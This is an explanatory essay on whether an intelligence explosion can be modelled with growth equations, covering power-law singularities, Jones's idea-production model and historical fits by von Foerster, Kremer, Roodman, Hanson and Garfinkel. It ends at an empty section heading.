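# Can an intelligence explosion be modelled with growth equations? What the models need and what the data can supply

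## How growth equations work and when they run to infinity

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway improvement of artificial intelligence (AI), in which machines design better machines, which in turn design better ones. The phrase comes from the statistician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. His *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) had already sketched the same step, with the explosion starting once people put a good enough machine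 to work on designing a better one.

Good's argument requires each machine to be better than the last, but leaves open by how much. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor designs one 5 per cent better, the next manages 2.5 per cent, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine improves on its designer, yet the endless series adds up to a gain of about 21 per cent. Economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, dispute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow on similar grounds in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They point out that it may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if a shortage of some other input holds the process back.

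The outcome depends on whether the improvements shrink, hold steady or grow, and researchers have tried to model this with equations. People disagree about whether any equation can describe such a process. Most of the equations are variations on one form, and a little calculus is enough to follow them.

### Rates of change, feedback and elasticity

Let A be the capability stock, the quantity that grows in a given model, whether knowledge, technology, or the efficiency of AI software. Its rate of change, dA/dt, is how much A gains per unit of time at a given moment. Its growth rate is that gain divided by A. If A is 200 and gains 10 a year, its rate of change is 10 a year and its growth rate is 5 per cent a year.

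A growth equation relates the rate at which a quantity A changes to the factors that determine that rate. If A itself is one of those factors, the equation has a feedback term. For example, the interest on a savings account is proportional to the balance and, once paid, raises the balance.

The strength of the feedback is an elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. Here the output is dA/dt and the input is A. If the elasticity is below 1, a one per cent rise in A raises dA/dt by less than one per cent, so A's growth rate falls as A grows. At exactly 1 the growth rate stays constant, and above 1 it keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this rise a self-sustaining acceleration if it happens without any increase in outside inputs such as staff and computing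 power.

### The power law and its solutions

The simplest equation with an adjustable elasticity is the power law:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the pace. The growth exponent p is the elasticity just described, and in this equation it has the same value at every level of A. (Some authors write r for it, among them *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI.)

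The equation gives the speed at each level of A. It does not directly give A at a date. One way to get that is to compute the path step by step: work out the speed, move A forward a little, work out the new speed, and continue. The other is to find a closed-form solution, an explicit formula for A at any date. The power law has one. Moving everything that involves A to one side and integrating from the starting level A0 gives, for any p other than 1:

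A^(1−p) = A0^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

For p below 1, the right-hand side increases linearly forever, and A grows as a power of time. A grows linearly when p = 0 and as the square of time when p = 1/2. A has no upper limit in these cases, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

When p = 1, growth is exponential and follows A = A0·e^(kt) instead of the formula above. Each doubling takes the same time, about 0.69 divided by k.

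For p above 1, the factor (1−p) is negative, so the right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a definite date. The left-hand side is now 1 divided by A^(p−1), and that can only shrink to zero if A grows beyond every bound. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for t gives the date:

t* = A0^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

This is a finite-time singularity, and the growth that leads up to it is hyperbolic growth.

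When p exceeds 1, A can double infinitely many times in a finite time, because each doubling takes only 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. With p = 2 the factor is one half, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and all the doublings together take two years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calculates t* similarly, by adding up the time that each small gain in A takes, from A0 to infinity. The sum is finite only when p exceeds 1.

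The present growth rate is kA0^(p−1), so t* equals 1 divided by the product of (p−1) and that rate. For something that now grows at 10 per cent a year, the singularity is 10 years away if p is 2, 50 years away if p is 1.2, 100 years away if p is 1.1 and 1,000 years away if p is 1.01. At p = 1 there is no singularity. Under the power law, a rising growth rate always leads to infinity at a finite date, but some other growth equations overtake every exponential and still give a finite A at every date.

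### Three curves that start out alike

If A0 = 1 and k = 0.1 a year, A starts out growing at 10 per cent a year whatever the exponent p. The solutions are (1 + 0.01t)^10 for p = 0.9, e^(0.1t) for p = 1, and (1 − 0.01t)^(−10) for p = 1.1.

| Year | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 50 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 90 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
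| 100 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

After ten years the outer curves lie within about 6 per cent of the middle one. After fifty years the highest is almost eighteen times the lowest, and at year 100 the highest reaches infinity.

An analyst who has only the first ten years of data is worse off than the table suggests, because k is unknown too. An exponential with k = 0.105 starts at 1 and reaches 2.87 in year 10, just as the p = 1.1 curve does, and in between the two never differ by more than about 1.4 per cent. By year 50 the exponential has reached 194 and the p = 1.1 curve 1,024. Telling them apart in the first decade would require measuring A to within roughly a per cent, and no existing measure of AI capability is nearly that precise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns more generally that tiny differences decide the outcome near the borderline between two kinds of growth,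 while measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy.

### Jones's equation for the production of ideas

The power law has no people in it. The equation that economists most often start from when they model AI research does, and it comes from the growth economist Charles Jones. Several models of around 1990 implied that the growth rate of knowledge depends on the number of researchers, so that an economy with ever more researchers should grow ever faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. Its central equation, in the notation now common in work on AI, is:

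dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive a researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Researchers working at the same time partly repeat one another's work, so twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as many ideas. Doubling the number of researchers doubles output if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5.

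The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock of ideas, A, grows. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) describes two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries make today's researchers more effective, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. But people may also find the most obvious ideas first, which makes the remaining ones harder to find. Jones combines the two effects in a single exponent, φ, which equals 1−β. When β is between 0 and 1, the first effect is stronger, so a researcher finds more new ideas per year as A grows, though too few to keep A growing at the same percentage rate. When β is above 1, a researcher finds fewer new ideas per year as A grows.

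Computer chips show how large the effect can be. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Jones and his co-authors Nick Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

If the number of researchers stays fixed, δL^λ is a constant and Jones's equation becomes the power law with p = 1−β. Since β is positive, p is below 1, so a fixed research staff can produce neither a singularity nor steady exponential growth. With β = 1 and the starting values of the example above, A gains 0.1 every year. After fifty years it has reached 6, and its growth rate has dropped from 10 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

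Steady growth therefore needs a growing research staff. Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is δL^λ/A^β. For that fraction to stay constant, its top and bottom must grow at the same rate, and this happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, a research workforce that grows by 4 per cent a year sustains 2 per cent annual growth in ideas. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is the number of times A doubles each time research input doubles. In Jones's account, L ultimately grows because the population grows, and his equation for ideas does not determine population growth. If AI systems do the research, L can depend on A, and the total exponent on A can then rise above 1.

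### What a singularity in a model means

One objection to a model in which A becomes infinite is that nothing real does. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, reports a strict version of this objection from growth theory in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. It holds that in a plausible account, knowledge must not become infinite within a finite time or, looking backwards, fall to zero at a finite date in the past. The power law meets both conditions only when its exponent is 1, which makes growth exponential. In the worked example, the p = 1.1 curve reaches infinity 100 years after the start, and the p = 0.9 curve hits zero 100 years before it.

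Sandberg argues that a model doesn't have to hold for all time. An equation with a singularity can fit present or near-future growth well and stop applying later, when something it leaves out becomes important. People already accept this for exponential growth. A population may grow exponentially for many generations before crowding slows it, and nobody rejects the exponential for the early period because it would eventually predict more animals than the planet could hold. Sandberg's answer seems right. It means that a singularity is not a reason to reject the equation, but also that modellers can't treat the date t* as a forecast of any event.

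The equation must stop applying by t*, the time at which its solution becomes infinite. Sandberg quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who describe singularities as "mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" that foreshadow a change of regime. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly says that some effect missing from the model must take over before t*, and that perhaps nobody who works on these models expects a literal infinity. Sandberg also lists infinite progress among the meanings of "technological singularity" but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible.

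The equation may still be useful over a wide range of A before it fails. If some limit stops the p = 1.1 curve at A = 1,000, the equation fails at about year 50, halfway to the singularity. If the limit is ten billion, the equation can hold until year 90. The equation has no term for a limit, so it can't be used to determine which case is closer to the truth.

Writers use the term "intelligence explosion" in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while others use it for any very rapid rise. Progress can speed up greatly even if the growth rate never rises again. If AI made all research ten times faster, the exponential in the worked example would have k = 1 instead of 0.1. A would reach 22,026 in ten years instead of a hundred, and it would remain finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes such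 a case, in which each year brings a decade of progress at the human pace, and notes that many of the dangers people associate with an explosion would still arise, even though the shape of the curve would not change.

Growth that runs to infinity can be hard to tell apart from an exponential that is speeding up. On the p = 1.1 curve, the growth rate rises from 10 per cent a year to 100 per cent in year 90. The growth rate of an exponential that AI gradually speeds up tenfold also rises from 10 per cent to 100, but then stays there. Ten years after reaching 100 per cent, A is infinite on the p = 1.1 curve, while on the exponential it has multiplied by about 22,000.

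## The view that history follows a hyperbolic curve

Some researchers argue that the power law with an exponent above 1 describes the growth of humanity over thousands of years. The essayist Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, notes that world population barely rose between 2000 and 1000 BCE but doubled between 1910 and 1960. If growth has sped up with size for thousands of years, an acceleration driven by AI would continue an old pattern, and the steady growth of recent decades would need explaining.

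### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gave a date on which world population would become infinite: Friday, 13 November 2026. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and they began from the usual account of animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food. As their number rises, the surplus of births over deaths per fly shrinks, and the population levels off. People can communicate, so they can also band together against hunger and other dangers. The authors therefore assumed that among people the surplus of births over deaths per head, which they called productivity, rises with the number of people N:

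productivity = a0 N^(1/k)

Multiplying by N gives dN/dt = a0 N^(1+1/k). This is the power law, with population as the capability stock and a growth exponent p of 1 + 1/k. Its solution is

N = K / (t0 − t)^k

where t0 is the date of the singularity and K sets the scale.

The researchers found 24 published estimates of world population for dates between the time of Christ and 1958. They dropped those that seemed to copy one another and fitted the formula to the rest by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. The results were t0 = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and k = 0.990. The root-mean-square error on the estimates they kept was about 7 per cent. A k of 0.990 means that p is about 2.01, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

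A curve with three fitted parameters described about a hundred generations of population growth, including several technological revolutions. Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures available in his day, and that Elizabeth I could have done so to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30.

Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect the population to become infinite. They ran the formula backwards for fun and found that it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster used the equation to draw attention to the practical point that a population growing ever faster is heading for trouble. The article's remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would keep births down to the number of deaths.

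The formula's later values can be compared with rounded United Nations and World Bank estimates of the actual population:

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Mid-2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | a little over 8 |

Forty years after publication, the formula's population estimate was only about 12 per cent too high, but by the start of 2026 it was too high by a factor of about 25. The stated margin of error doesn't account for the gap. Moving t0 to the late end of its range, in 2032, and leaving the other two numbers unchanged still gives about 29 billion people at the start of 2026. In October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, there is no sign of the population explosion.

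### More people, more ideas, more food

The equation fits for two thousand years and then fails badly. The fit could be a coincidence, or the equation could describe a real process that stopped. The economist Michael Kremer proposed such a process in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

Suppose that every person has some small chance of making a useful discovery, and that everyone can then use it. Twice as many people make twice as many discoveries, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Suppose also that people live near subsistence, as most did until about 1800. Better technology then produces more food, more children survive, and population rises until income per person falls back to its original level. The larger population makes discoveries faster, and the cycle repeats.

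A few lines of algebra turn this into von Foerster's equation. Let P be population, A the level of technology, and f the share of land in production. Land is fixed, so output is

Y = A P^(1−f)

and output per person is A/P^f. If population always adjusts until output per person is back at subsistence, A must stay proportional to P^f. The growth rate of A is then f times the growth rate of P. Since the growth rate of A is also proportional to P, so is the growth rate of P, and therefore dP/dt is proportional to P². The exponent is 2, almost exactly what von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting.

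This version assumes that researchers never duplicate work and that ideas never become harder to find. Putting Jones's λ and β into the same steps gives a more general exponent for population:

p = 1 + λ − βf

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than βf. The feedback loop weakens when ideas are harder to find, and this effect is stronger when a fixed resource such as land matters more to production.

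Kremer also looked for evidence that didn't depend on total world population. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several inhabited regions off from one another. If they all started with similar technology, the larger regions should have been further ahead when contact resumed around 1500, because they could feed more people, who would produce more ideas. He found that technology did follow the order of size, with the joined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa most advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the people had died out.

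The ranking supports the mechanism, since a curve fitted to world totals makes no prediction about individual regions such as Tasmania. But there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia, for example, had more plants and animals suitable for farming. The ranking also doesn't determine the exponent, because any loop in which more people produce more ideas would predict the same order. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered fitting growth equations to separate regions but concluded that the record for the Americas before European contact is too short and uncertain.

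Feedback between population and technology doesn't guarantee a singularity. Roodman recounts that Kremer adapted his model from one that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, which includes the same kind of feedback. Lee used a slightly different mathematical form, and his solutions can grow ever faster without reaching infinity at any date.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman's model is the most careful statistical version of the hyperbolic view. It uses gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, as its capability stock. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) says he chose output over population because he thinks it better indicates the capacity to innovate. His series, in 1990 dollars, runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early figures are rough reconstructions.

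In simplified form, his equation for output Y is

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock

The first term represents feedback, as society reinvests part of its output in whatever makes it productive. B is the elasticity of that term with respect to output, so the growth exponent p is 1 + B. The constant δ stands for wear and loss, unlike the δ in Jones's equation. The shocks arrive continuously and change the level of Y, which changes all later growth. In this model, a Bronze Age plague can delay industry by centuries, and an early invention can bring it forward. Kremer's statistical method had treated shocks as errors added to a fixed path.

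Roodman chose the parameters that make the recorded history most probable, calculating the probability of each observation from the one before it. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which makes p about 1.55. When he simulated thousands of histories from 10,000 BCE, actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When he simulated from 2019, the median date of the singularity was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. The probability that a path never explodes came out at about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible without making it inevitable.

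That tiny probability holds only if the equation is right, and Roodman's test suggests that it is not. For each date from 1600 on, he fitted the model to earlier data only and calculated the percentile of actual output among the simulated values. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and Roodman found that the four values since 1990 were all low. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier pattern implies, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

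Under the power law, output with an exponent of 1.55 that is 28 years from its singularity would grow by about 6.5 per cent a year. Actual world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by only about 3.7 per cent a year.

The forecast date also changes as data are added. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median singularity date was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moved it to 2047. An older reconstruction of world output by the economist Brad De Long, also ended in 2000, gives 2022, which has already passed. Errors in the ancient figures matter less. When Roodman scaled all the figures up or down in line with their uncertainty, which is largest for the oldest, the date moved only to 2043 or 2050.

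The choice of which quantity to fit matters far more. The same model has a median singularity in 2175 when fitted to population. It performs badly when fitted to output per person, as the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. Even for population, the exponent depends on the method. Kremer's two estimates of B, 1.03 and 1.22, put p between 2.0 and 2.2, while Roodman's estimate of B is about half of 1.03.

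Roodman's argument from theory holds up better than his date. The growth model that economists usually teach produces steady growth because it assumes, without explaining why, that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates. Roodman shows what happens if output is reinvested in every input. In his example, labour, capital, education and technology each start at one unit, and output starts at 1. Each generation adds an amount equal to output to every input, so the inputs go from 1 to 2 to 6 to 42. Doubling labour, capital and education together doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764, multiplying by 4, then 9, then 49.

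This can happen even when ideas are getting harder to find, because a richer world can afford more research. With λ at 1, Roodman's larger model gives the same condition as the population formula above: growth can accelerate as long as βf is below 1. He gives natural resources a share f of 0.1, so β must be below 10. His reworking of American research data from Jones and co-authors puts β at about 4, well below that limit. If the share of fixed resources were a third, the limit would be 3, and a β of 4 would be too high. The claim that accelerating growth is the natural case therefore depends on fixed resources having a small share.

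Roodman takes the singularity as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable and could turn sharply up or down. He does not expect infinite output. In one simulation, he let economic activity use up natural resources, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He names AI as the most plausible cause of another upward turn.

### Why the curve failed

Technology kept improving, but the loop broke at the step from food to people. As countries grew richer, people had fewer children. Roodman gives the worldwide average as 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation, which he takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that modern technology made skills more valuable, so parents put their resources into educating a few children.

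Sources disagree about when population left the curve. Alexander puts the break in 1961, right after the doomsday article appeared, while the physicist Victor Yakovenko puts it after 2000. The answer depends partly on whether one looks at the growth rate or the total population. The doomsday formula sets the growth rate at 0.99 divided by the number of years left before doomsday, which gives 1.7 per cent for 1968. Actual growth peaked that year at 2.1 per cent, according to Roodman, and had halved by 2020, when the formula gives 14 per cent.

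The population was therefore larger than the formula predicted when growth began to slow, and it remained so until the mid-1990s. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists a note he published in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Anyone who checked the forecast against population totals would have thought it was doing well for more than twenty years after its mechanism had begun to fail.

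*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) also casts doubt on the earlier part of the curve. It plots 1 divided by population against time, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. A hyperbola with k = 1 appears on this plot as a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity, so any departure is easy to see. The data follow such a line only from about 1700 to 2000. The line would reach zero in 2030, close to von Foerster's date, but the data bend away from it after 2000.

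Before 1700 the data follow a much slower curve, which reaches infinity in the year 3130. If that curve had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today. Yakovenko finds that the speed of population growth quadrupled around 1693 and attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels.

Yakovenko's fit implies that a forecaster in 1700 would have misdated the singularity by about eleven centuries. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years, or with Alexander's remark that an ancient Egyptian with modern methods would have forecast a singularity in the early twenty-first century. Alexander's essay also presents an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the industrial revolution was not a break in the growth of total output. On this account, faster technological progress outran the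 rate at which people can reproduce, so growth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. But Yakovenko's result for population and Roodman's percentiles for output both suggest that the pace of growth did change.

Yakovenko adds a term borrowed from physics that replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This prediction may also be wrong. The World Bank counted 8.06 billion people in mid-2023, and with growth of about 70 million a year, the population would have passed his peak around the end of 2025.

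Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, fit the same twelve thousand years with a different equation, in which the growth rate rises exponentially with population. They place the break around 1970. Had the earlier regime continued, the population in their equation would have reached infinity perhaps as early as 2053. Three accelerating equations fitted to much the same population history thus give singularities in 2026, 2030 and 2053. This is an example of a more general problem with inferring an equation from past data.

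The end of the population boom may also explain steady economic growth. Once extra output no longer leads to extra people, the number of researchers L in Jones's equation no longer depends on technology, and growth settles at a rate proportional to the growth rate of the research workforce. Alexander's chart of the world economy's doubling time shows it falling for thousands of years, then no longer falling from around 1960. A reader objected that the horizontal axis counts years before 2020, and that counting back from 2050 or 2100 instead lets a straight line also pass close to the recent points. Christiano's version avoids this problem by putting the size of the economy on the horizontal axis, and it shows the same break.

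The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because output per person in the leading economies stopped accelerating long before world population growth peaked. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, notes that it has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. Roodman adds that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7 per cent. If the number of researchers had grown only as fast as the population, income growth should have slowed. A rising share of people went into research, which may have made up the difference. But steady growth would then result from two trends that happened to cancel out, and Roodman considers it less well explained than the long acceleration before it.

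### Whether AI would restore the link

If the curve failed because rising output stopped adding researchers, it might resume once rising output can add them again. Davidson (2021) develops this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. For most of the last 10,000 years, rising output increased labour, capital and technology, and growth accelerated. When birth rates fell, rising output stopped increasing labour. AI systems that can do people's work would restore this effect, because a richer economy could build more of them. Davidson asks whether world output could then grow by more than 30 per cent a year, which he calls explosive growth.

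Alexander makes a similar case, and credits Christiano with most of his essay's good ideas. He argues that AI could turn money into researchers, whose discoveries would bring in more money to pay for more AI.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by a colleague of Roodman's, points out that models with diminishing returns to research are compatible with steady growth since 1880. The same models allow super-exponential growth if more output leads to more people. They therefore explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed, and they specify the condition under which acceleration would return. This is a better argument than extending a line on a chart. Someone who accepts these models can reject Roodman's date of 2047 and still expect AI to speed growth up.

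The argument can't take its exponent from history, because the values of 2.01 and 1.55 come from a world in which the researchers were people who had to be fed from the land. In the population formula, p = 1 + λ − βf, the values of λ, β and f could all be different for machines. A thousand copies of one AI system might repeat one another's work more than a thousand people would, which would lower λ, or they might share results so quickly that λ rises. Ideas for better AI software may become harder to find at a different rate from ideas for better farming, which would change β. Machines need chips and electricity rather than farmland, so f would have to measure whichever of their inputs can't be expanded.

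Modest changes in these terms alter the conclusion. With λ = 1 and β = 4, the exponent is 1.6 if fixed inputs have a share of 0.1. At a share of 0.25 it is exactly 1, and growth is exponential. At a share of one third it is about 0.67, and growth slows even with the link from output to researchers fully restored. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) puts growth in world output at about 3 per cent a year since 1900. If the power law applied from that starting rate, the singularity would be 33 years away with an exponent of 2.01, 61 years away with 1.55, and 333 years away with 1.1.

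The old loop also ran without anyone planning it, because people who had enough to eat had children, and some of those children had new ideas. AI systems that do research exist only if someone decides to pay for them, and the share of output that goes to them could rise or fall with profits, prices and laws. Roodman lists fixed investment rates among the weaknesses of his own model, and says they become more of a problem as growth departs from its usual path. A model of AI research therefore needs its own account of how much output goes to these systems.

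## The view that history is a series of exponential phases

The break that Yakovenko found around 1693 allows a different reading of history, in which growth was exponential for very long periods and jumped to a much faster rate a few times. The best-known model of this kind is in the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, last revised December 2000). Hanson calls these periods modes. Within a mode the growth exponent p is 1, so no mode reaches a singularity.

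### Three modes in two million years

Hanson's capability stock is world output, and his figures come mostly from De Long. Estimates based on economic records reach back only a century or two. For earlier dates, De Long estimated output from population, using a simple relation between population growth and income per person that seems to hold for poor societies. Hanson distrusted the figures for dates before 10,000 BCE, which all came from a single 1960 source. He replaced them with two newer population estimates of 10,000 people around 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The series has 54 data points.

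He first fitted a sum of exponentials to output Y:

Y = c₁e^(g₁t) + c₂e^(g₂t) + …

A fast-growing term can start too small to notice and later make up nearly the whole total, which then grows at that term's rate. Four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fit the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent. Hanson had trouble interpreting the 58-year term, which seems to be there only because the change to industry took longer than a plain sum allows.

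His preferred version therefore joins the modes with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists normally use to combine inputs such as labour and machines:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode and y the new one. The combined growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. If a is large, the bigger mode has nearly all the weight and the changeover is abrupt. If a is close to zero, the weights shift slowly. With a = 1 the formula is the plain sum. Three exponentials joined in this way have an average error of 1.7 per cent:

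| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Increase in output due to the mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 580-fold by 2000 |

The fitted value of *a* is 2.4 for the change to farming, which Hanson finds plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For the change to industry it is only 0.094. He reads this as a sign that farming and industry helped each other, so that growth rose gradually. In this fit, the change to industry was still under way in 2000. The economy was then doubling about every 15 years, and this was due to fall to 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12 per cent a year.

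### Extrapolating from two transitions

The world economy's doubling time shrank by a factor of about 246 when farming replaced hunting, and by about 144 when industry replaced farming. If it shrank by one of these factors again, the economy would double every 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

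Two ratios are very little evidence, but Hanson called the changes in growth rate "remarkably consistent" in a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. Whether they look consistent depends on which formula is fitted. In the four-term sum, which fits almost as well, the doubling time shrinks by factors of about 267, 15 and 4, and the next doubling time could be anything from two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson gets a third ratio by counting an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. He grants that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output.

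The first ratio also depends on a hunting mode with hardly any data. Growth from 10,000 people to half a million over 1.25 million years requires one doubling every 221,000 years. Growth from half a million to about 4 million in 10,000 BCE requires one doubling roughly every 250,000 years. These three population estimates determine the doubling time of 224,000 years, but they can't show whether growth between them was steady. Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor.

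Dates are even harder to extrapolate. If the industrial mode had raised output by as much as one of the previous two, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the doublings that occur while each mode dominates moves the date to 2067 or 2075. Hanson refitted his models to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with the 37-fold growth of the following century. The four-term sum forecast 35-fold growth. The CES version forecast only 22-fold growth because its date for the changeover to industry shifted from 2020 to 2060. Its doubling time for industry barely changed. Hanson concluded that the model is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

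### A jump without a singularity

If AI starts a new mode, growth will speed up for some years and then settle at a constant, much higher rate, so output will still be finite at every date. Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause. In his illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 per cent of its previous value. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

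The growth rate of the whole economy would give almost no warning of a new mode. In the year before the mode becomes noticeable, it raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 per cent of its previous value. On this view, the early sign would be a small sector that doubles much faster than the rest of the economy. Most such sectors slow down once the size of the rest of the economy limits them, so fast growth in AI is consistent with a new mode but doesn't prove that one has begun.

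A series of exponential modes also avoids a singularity only if the jumps eventually stop. Suppose every mode lasts nine doublings and grows 150 times faster than the one before. The industrial mode then lasts 57 years, the next about 20 weeks, and the one after that less than a day. All the modes after industry together take about 20 weeks, so output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman makes this point in a reply to a critic of the hyperbolic view, as an argument against treating phases as the less extreme hypothesis. Hanson considers an endless series of modes unreasonable and expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives another reason for acceleration to end, which is that each cycle of improvement takes some minimum time.

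### How much the early figures can bear

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel challenged the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginnings of farming to the twentieth century. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition explains the figures at least as well.

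Garfinkel also fitted the equation

growth rate of population = aP^b

to the estimates up to 1700. The exponent b corresponds to Roodman's B, so zero means exponential growth. His confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. It excludes Kremer's value of roughly 1 but includes both steady growth and a fairly strong acceleration. Garfinkel adds that the result means little in either direction, because the underlying numbers are so unreliable.

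Paul Christiano, whose arguments Alexander had drawn on, showed in a long reply that the population estimate for the year 1 can determine whether growth appears to have sped up. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same pace would imply about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, that slower pace implies about 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which is much easier to believe. Christiano accepted that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and that the data therefore can't establish an acceleration between the spread of farming and 1500.

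As a partial substitute for censuses, archaeologists count radiocarbon-dated remains from each period and use the number as a rough indicator of population. These series often show separate bursts of growth between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, which archaeologists usually link to the start of intensive farming in the region. Garfinkel considers the series the best-grounded evidence and finds them weakly at odds with a smooth hyperbola, though he put the chance that they can't distinguish the two views at about one in three. Christiano doubts that the counts track population at all when people change how they live and what they leave behind.

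The data for the centuries after 1500 are better, but they cover only one acceleration. Christiano thinks a hyperbola fits this period better, because growth rose over several hundred years and three clean exponentials fit that rise badly. Garfinkel answers that a transition between phases can take a few centuries and need not follow a simple formula. The one-time introduction of crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, also raised population in this period. Even these better data are uncertain. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent.

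### The case for a single curve

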